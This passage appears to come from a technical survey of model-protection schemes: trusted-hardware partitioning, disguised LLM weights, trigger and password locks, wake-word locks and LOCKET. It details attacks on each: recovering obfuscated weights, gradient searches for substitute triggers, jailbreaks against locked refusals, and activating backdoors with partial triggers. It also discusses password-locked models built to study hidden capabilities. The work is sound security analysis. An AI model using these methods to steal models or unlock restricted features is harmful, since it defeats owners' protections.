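The ratios are partly due to a very low baseline. A copy made without the model's weights scored 19.88% here, but 72.68% in *DeepSteal*, where the attacker had thousands of labelled images, so "as safe as a black box" can mean very different levels of protection. The copies' absolute accuracy is more informative, and several are accurate enough to replace the original.

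These figures measure model stealing. Zhang and colleagues also tested membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a given picture was in the training data, and found that the five designs leaked more than a fully protected model. Neither result covers adversarial inputs. An attacker could probably prepare such inputs effectively on a copy that shares most of the victim's weights, but the *DeepSteal* results are a reason to test this instead of inferring it from accuracy.

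Hiding more layers helps, but no fixed amount works reliably. To protect an AlexNet by hiding its deepest layers, the owner would have to run all of the computation in the trusted environment for CIFAR-10, but only 39.44% of it for STL10, another image dataset. Zhang and colleagues found no way to predict the amount needed without running the attack.

They blame the practice of training the whole network on private data before choosing which part to hide, because by then private information has spread through all the weights. TEESlice reverses this order. The owner takes a public model as a fixed backbone, attaches small private *slices*, and trains only the slices. A pruning step removes slices for as long as accuracy holds up. The slices run in the trusted environment and the backbone runs outside, so no exposed weight has been trained on private data. This gave roughly the protection of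 hiding the whole model, with less than a tenth of the overhead of the other designs and no measurable loss of accuracy. Li, Zhang and colleagues later extended the method to large language models, using LoRA to keep the private part small.

TEESlice protects convincingly against model theft, but it may not help against adversarial inputs. Its public backbone resembles the exposed layers that Yoshida and Fujino attacked in the *eNNclave* setting. The private slices change the backbone's features, so attacks built on the backbone should transfer less well, but how much less is an open question. An attacker could try such an attack without querying the device.

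### Disguised weights in language models

Designers of on-device language models have mostly tried to expose all the large weight matrices only in disguised form. The trusted hardware disguises a matrix, an ordinary processor multiplies by it, and the trusted hardware corrects the result. This works only if the correction takes much less computation than the multiplication, so the disguise has to be simple.

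ArrowCloak, from *Game of Arrows* (2025), is one such disguise. It replaces each column $w_i$ of a weight matrix with

$$\bar w_i=p_iw_i+q_iv,$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are secret numbers and $v$ is a secret vector, and then shuffles the columns. Adding $v$ changes each column's direction, which is meant to stop an attacker from matching it with the same column in the public model.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) broke this scheme by using the fact that every column in a matrix has the same $v$. Suppose $v=(0,0,1)$ and a private column is $(3,4,1)$. With $p=2$ and $q=10$, the device exposes $2(3,4,1)+10v=(6,8,12)$, which points in a very different direction. But once the attacker drops the third coordinate, the remaining $(6,8)$ points the same way as $(3,4)$. In a real matrix, $v$ doesn't lie along one coordinate, but it is usually the strongest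 pattern the columns share, so standard linear algebra can find and remove it. The attacker then matches the columns with those of the public model and estimates $p_i$ and $q_i$ for each.

The attack needs no queries and no training data. It matched at least 99.92% of columns, and the rebuilt classifiers, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors, a standard problem in cryptography. Liu and colleagues point out that the designers only rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to look like that problem, which is not a reduction.

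Using more mask vectors makes the model harder to rebuild but gives the trusted hardware more work. With 64 of them, a rebuilt BERT still agreed with the original 95.53% of the time. With 512, agreement fell to 48.05%, no better than guessing on a task with two labels, although the attack still matched 99.98% of the columns. BERT's columns have only 768 entries, so with 512 mask vectors the trusted hardware does much of the computation that the disguise was supposed to save.

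Changing the secrets regularly is another common precaution, but it can help an attacker. Collapse, the attack in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, records the disguised matrix after each change. The masks differ between versions while the private weights stay the same, and four versions are enough to separate them. Keeping the secrets fixed would leave Collapse with only one version, but it wouldn't protect ArrowCloak, because Liu and colleagues' attack needs only one.

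## When the input itself is the key

In the designs covered so far, an attacker may control the input image, but the owner's hardware or server applies the key. With a trigger lock, the key is part of the input, so anyone who can alter an input can try to make a key, using much the same methods that produce adversarial examples.

### Searching for a key instead of an error

PGD looks for a small change $d$ that raises the loss on one picture. A thief facing a trigger lock looks for one pattern $t$ that lowers the average loss on many pictures:

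$$\max_{\|d\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+d),y\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_t\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L\big(f(x\oplus t),y\big)\big],$$

where $x\oplus t$ is the picture with the pattern pasted in. Both searches use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, but follow it in opposite directions. The second is harder in one way, because the same pattern has to work on every picture. But the thief is altering their own pictures and has nobody to deceive, so the pattern can be as large and visible as they like, provided it leaves enough of the picture to classify.

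Suppose a lock computes $2t_1-t_2+2t_3-t_4$ from four pixels in a corner of the input, each with a value from 0 to 1. The network's accuracy improves as this sum grows and is back to normal once the sum passes 3. The genuine key is $(1,0,1,0)$, which gives 4. A thief who has the weights starts from four grey pixels, $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$, which give 1. From the gradient, they learn to raise the first and third pixels and lower the other two. Changing each pixel by 0.35 produces $(0.85,0.15,0.85,0.15)$, which gives 3.1 and so restores normal accuracy without matching the key.

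A $3\times3$ colour patch can take about $10^{65}$ forms, but the thief needs only one of the many that work.

Yang and colleagues ran this search on *Authority Backdoor*, their own lock, whose $3\times3$ trigger comes from a physical unclonable function in the authorised device. They first tried two standard tools for recovering backdoor triggers, which restored the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 to only 31.10% and 34.77%. Both tools look for a pattern that makes the network assign every picture to the same class, but this trigger makes it label each picture correctly.

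Yang and colleagues then wrote an attack that was adaptive in the strict sense. It optimises a pattern together with a mask, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, and it penalises large masks. The substitute it found covered the equivalent of about four pixels and restored accuracy to 94.26%, slightly more than the 94.13% that the genuine trigger gives. (The paper's text puts the figure at 91.84%.) Without this attack, the lock would have looked fairly secure.

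The search used labelled pictures from the test set, so the restored accuracy may be slightly too high, and the paper does not report how many pictures a thief would need. The attack was also less reliable on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. It restored a 50-layer ResNet to 47.53% accuracy, compared with 57.19% with the genuine trigger, but restored an 18-layer ResNet to only 14.10%, compared with 53.03%.

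### Certifying that the lock stays shut

To stop the search, Yang and colleagues turned to *randomised smoothing*, a way of proving that small changes cannot alter a prediction. The owner trains the network on pictures with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every value. To classify a picture, the system adds fresh noise many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes a vote. If the winning label has a probability of at least $p_A$ on a noisy copy, no change with an L2 length below

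$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It is 0 at one half, 0.84 at 80% and 2.33 at 99%. At $\sigma=0.9$, a label that wins 80% of the time is therefore safe against changes of length 0.76, and one that wins 99% of the time against changes of length 2.1.

People normally use such a certificate to protect correct answers. In a trigger lock, it must also protect wrong answers, so that without the key the network stays wrong whatever small pattern the thief adds.

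I see two difficulties with this, and the first is one of logic.

The genuine trigger has to change the vote, so it must be longer than $R$ on every picture it unlocks. The certificate can therefore rule out only substitutes shorter than the genuine trigger, and a thief need not stay within that limit. The certificate also needs a clear winner in the vote. Yang and colleagues train the locked network on random wrong labels, so its votes on a plain picture may well be spread over several classes. If no label reaches one half, the formula gives no protected radius. The paper states the certificate as a goal but reports no radii, so it is unknown how many locked pictures have a protected radius.

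The measured results look better than this argument would suggest. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the noise training.

| Network and data | Genuine trigger, before | Substitute, before | $\sigma$ | Genuine trigger, after | No trigger, after | Substitute, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.13 | 94.26 | 0.9 | 78.48 | 14.34 | 14.18 |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 98.55 | 97.62 | 1.5 | 62.75 | 14.64 | 14.24 |
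| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 53.03 | 14.10 | 1.4 | 18.52 | 12.18 | 12.86 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 85.20 | 86.15 | 0.48 | 60.88 | 31.95 | 28.10 |

On CIFAR-10, the substitute no longer gives the thief any advantage over using no trigger. This protection lowers authorised customers' accuracy by nearly 16 points on the ResNet and 24 on the transformer. On Tiny ImageNet, authorised customers get only 18.52% accuracy, about six points more than a thief gets without a trigger.

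It is also unclear what the last column measures. Yang and colleagues write that "the same adaptive trigger" became ineffective, and explain that the hardened network is designed to receive a noisy version of the key. If they reused a pattern found on the original network, they tested only whether it transfers to a differently trained one. A thief would repeat the search on the hardened network, averaging the gradient over the noise, as Athalye and colleagues did against randomised defences.

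Smoothing might be more useful to honest customers. The certificate also applies to pictures with the genuine trigger. Most votes on those pictures should go to the correct label, so the certificate could guarantee some resistance to ordinary adversarial examples. Yang and colleagues don't calculate this guarantee or attack the unlocked model.

### Imitating a key without the weights

A thief may not need the model's weights to find a substitute for the key. *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) attacks a related kind of lock, in which the "key" is the general look of the pictures. A model locked this way might classify CIFAR-10 pictures well but fail on pictures of similar objects from another dataset.

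The attack trains a second network to redraw unauthorised pictures in the authorised style while keeping the object recognisable. It uses only the locked model's scores, estimating gradients by making small changes and comparing the results. It raised accuracy on unauthorised pictures by up to 55.7 percentage points, and was up to 34.2 points more accurate than earlier attacks that retrain the weights.

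The attacker had 1% of the authorised pictures, which are in effect examples of the key. Someone who steals a model with a hardware trigger has no such examples. The result therefore shows that scores alone can guide a search for a disguise, but not that they would be enough to defeat *Authority Backdoor*.

### Passwords for language models

In a password-locked language model, the key is a phrase in the prompt. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models for research in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. Their models imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains the password, which gives evaluators a known hidden ability to look for. The researchers warn that the results depend on how well the model is locked as well as how strong the unlocking method is. The same caution applies to tests of commercial locks.

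In *Identity Lock*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) use the idea to protect a company whose access credentials for a fine-tuned model have leaked. They put wake words such as "Hey! SylphicMind!" at the start of 90% of the training prompts and replace the answers to the other 10% with a refusal. Most of the resulting models refused nearly every question without the wake words, but GPT-4o mini still answered 19.45% of a set of medical questions.

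Su and colleagues tested whether other words would work by trying six substitutes on a model locked with an ordinary word and six on a model locked with an invented one.

| Lock word | Substitute | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid | Bright, Lively | 99.81% each |
| | Vibrant | 100% |
| | Spark | 33.09% |
| | Echo | 17.29% |
| | Random characters | 3.53% |
| SylphicMind | EtherealMind | 99.81% |
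| | AiryIntellect, SpiritConsciousness | 0.19% each |
| | Echo, Spark, random characters | 0% |

All three synonyms unlocked the first model, and one of three unlocked the second. Su and colleagues conclude that invented words are safer, which seems right, but they compared only two words, using a dozen guesses. They also argue that an owner would notice the many refusals if an attacker worked through a dictionary. But an attacker who guessed "EtherealMind" would have needed only one try, and since the wake words contain the model's name, an attacker may not have to guess.

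The training data probably explains why synonyms of the wake words also work. It contains prompts with the right wake words and prompts with none, but no prompts with wrong ones, so training does not teach the model to distinguish "Vivid" from "Vibrant". Yan's *SpanKey* avoids this by penalising good answers under wrong keys. Su and colleagues did not run an optimised search for substitute wake words, so none of their tests was adaptive.

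Research on backdoors suggests that such a search would often succeed. A backdoored language model behaves normally until a secret phrase triggers hidden behaviour, so, like a locked model, it must detect a trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tested random fragments of a five-token trigger. In a small Gemma model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama usually needed three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was harder to trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that alternative trigger words can activate a backdoor.

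However, word order can matter a great deal. In *BadEngram* (2026), the full trigger worked 96.60% of the time and its first five tokens 79.75%, but the same tokens scrambled worked only 0.08% of the time. Someone planting a backdoor also has less reason to train the model to reject near misses than someone building a lock, so a carefully trained lock could be stricter than any of these models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found a second weakness in backdoored models, which tend to memorise the examples that contain the trigger and will often reproduce them. *Identity Lock* repeats its wake words in nine-tenths of the training prompts, which seems very likely to make a model memorise them. Su and colleagues do not test whether their models reveal the words.

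### Locket: refusal without a password

He, Duddu and Asokan (2025), in *LOCKET*, want to sell individual features of a chatbot, such as mathematics or coding, and they object that customers can share a password. Their system, Locket, has no secret key, so it is not a keyed model in the strict sense. It works in four steps:

1. For each paid feature, the provider trains an adapter, a small addition to the weights that makes the model refuse questions requiring that feature.
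2. When a customer logs in, the system looks up what they have paid for.
3. It adds together the adapters for everything else and attaches the sum to the model.
4. If the sum is too strong, it scales the sum down.

The last step is necessary because all the adapters push the model towards refusing. With several attached, it answered even permitted questions with "Sorry, sorry". He and colleagues measure the strength of a weight change $\Delta W$ by its spectral norm $\|\Delta W\|_2$, the most by which it can stretch any vector, and limit the combined change in each layer to

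$$\|\Delta W\|_2\le \tau\max_i\|\Delta W_i\|_2,$$

where $\Delta W_i$ is the change from adapter $i$ and $\tau$ is at most 1. If three adapters of strength 1 all push in the same direction, their sum has strength 3, and $\tau=0.8$ reduces it to 0.8.

To make the refusals hard to evade, He and colleagues use adversarial training on the model's hidden activations instead of its input. They look for the change to the activations most likely to make the model answer, then train the adapter to refuse despite it.

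With up to four features locked, accuracy on every locked feature was zero, and accuracy on the others stayed within seven percentage points of the original. With six or seven locked, accuracy on some locked features was as high as 12%. Password locking was less effective when several features were locked. In a mathematics model, locking both mathematics and database queries with a password reduced mathematics accuracy only from 40% to 35%.

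### How the two locks stood up to attack

He et al. then attacked both kinds of lock with four families of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a refusal). They tested nine combinations of model and locked feature, using 1,000 questions from each feature's dataset. The table gives the range of attack success rates, with the average in brackets.

| Type of attack | Password lock | Locket |
|---|---|---|
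| Prompts with many examples | 12–92% (57%) | 0–2% (0.3%) |
| Gradient-guided search | 25–87% (49%) | 1–3% (2%) |
| Tree search by another language model | 55–94% (81%) | 2–3% (3%) |
| Strategy search by another language model | 68–97% (87%) | 3–5% (4%) |

An attack counted as a success if the response contained no refusal words such as "sorry", so the success rate measures whether the model tried to answer, not whether it was right. The mathematics model solves only 40% of its problems without a lock, so a 95% success rate against its password lock cannot mean that the attacker got 95% of the correct answers. Yang and colleagues' measure, restored accuracy, better reflects what a thief gains.

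The comparison also changes two things at once, because Locket has no password and uses adversarial training, while the password-locked models had no such training. The training could account for most of the difference. He and colleagues consider adding it to a password lock but reject the idea because attackers could extract and share the passwords and the owner would have to retrain for every new feature. Those objections are reasonable, but they don't address how well such a lock would resist these attacks.

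He et al. call an attack adaptive if it improves its prompts using feedback from a copy of the target. The three search attacks do this, but the prompts with many examples do not. Carlini et al. use the term for attacks designed to defeat a specific defense. None of the four meets that definition, because all are general-purpose jailbreaks that were not designed to defeat Locket's training or its way of combining adapters.

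The gradient-guided search looks particularly weak. It has the most access to the model, yet it succeeded less often against password locks than the two attacks that work from the model's responses. Athalye et al. list this pattern as a warning sign of obfuscated gradients, although the search may have been too short at only 125 steps. Either way, its low success rate against Locket is poor evidence that a longer or better search would fail. He et al. themselves expect that stronger attacks may succeed.

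All of these attacks are meant to open a locked feature. Neither He and colleagues nor Su and colleagues test whether an altered question could make the model give a paying customer a wrong answer.

### Locks that check the key exactly

If a lock accepts keys that are almost right, an attacker can start from one and improve it. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) avoids this with a system that is also called LOCKET but works differently. The key is a string of 20 letters and digits, which the owner's private tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) turns into one special token. The tokenizer splits a mistyped key into ordinary tokens instead.

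A small network called a router reads the model's hidden state at the position of the key and selects one of two adapters. One was trained on the owner's private documents, the other on copies with the personal details masked. The model processes text from left to right, so nothing that comes after the key can affect the choice. The router chose correctly for all 3,922 test prompts, which included jailbreaks and corrupted keys. Shaaban and Elmahallawy also tried each of the 128,259 tokens in the vocabulary in the key's position, and only the genuine key worked. However, they had used earlier sweeps to find the tokens that came closest to working, and had trained the router to reject them.

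This design has another advantage over suppressing an ability that the model still has, because a jailbreak without the key reaches only an adapter that was never trained on the masked details. When Shaaban and Elmahallawy increased the sampled responses from 500 to 15,000, the number of personal details leaked with the correct key rose from 3 to 46, while without it the number never exceeded 3. They leave adaptive searches of the router's inputs and attempts to recover the key from the model's behaviour to future work.

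*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) replaces the learned key with a digital signature. A separate circuit checks the signature that comes with each input and passes on the network's real answer only if the signature is valid. To find a substitute key, an attacker would have to forge a signature, and the check has no gradient to guide the search.

Both designs assume an attacker who can only send queries. Someone with the files could attach Shaaban and Elmahallawy's private adapter directly, or disconnect Ngo and colleagues' circuit and use the classifier behind it. *Authority Backdoor* is harder to remove because the network is trained to depend on the trigger, but that dependence also allows a gradient search to find a substitute trigger.
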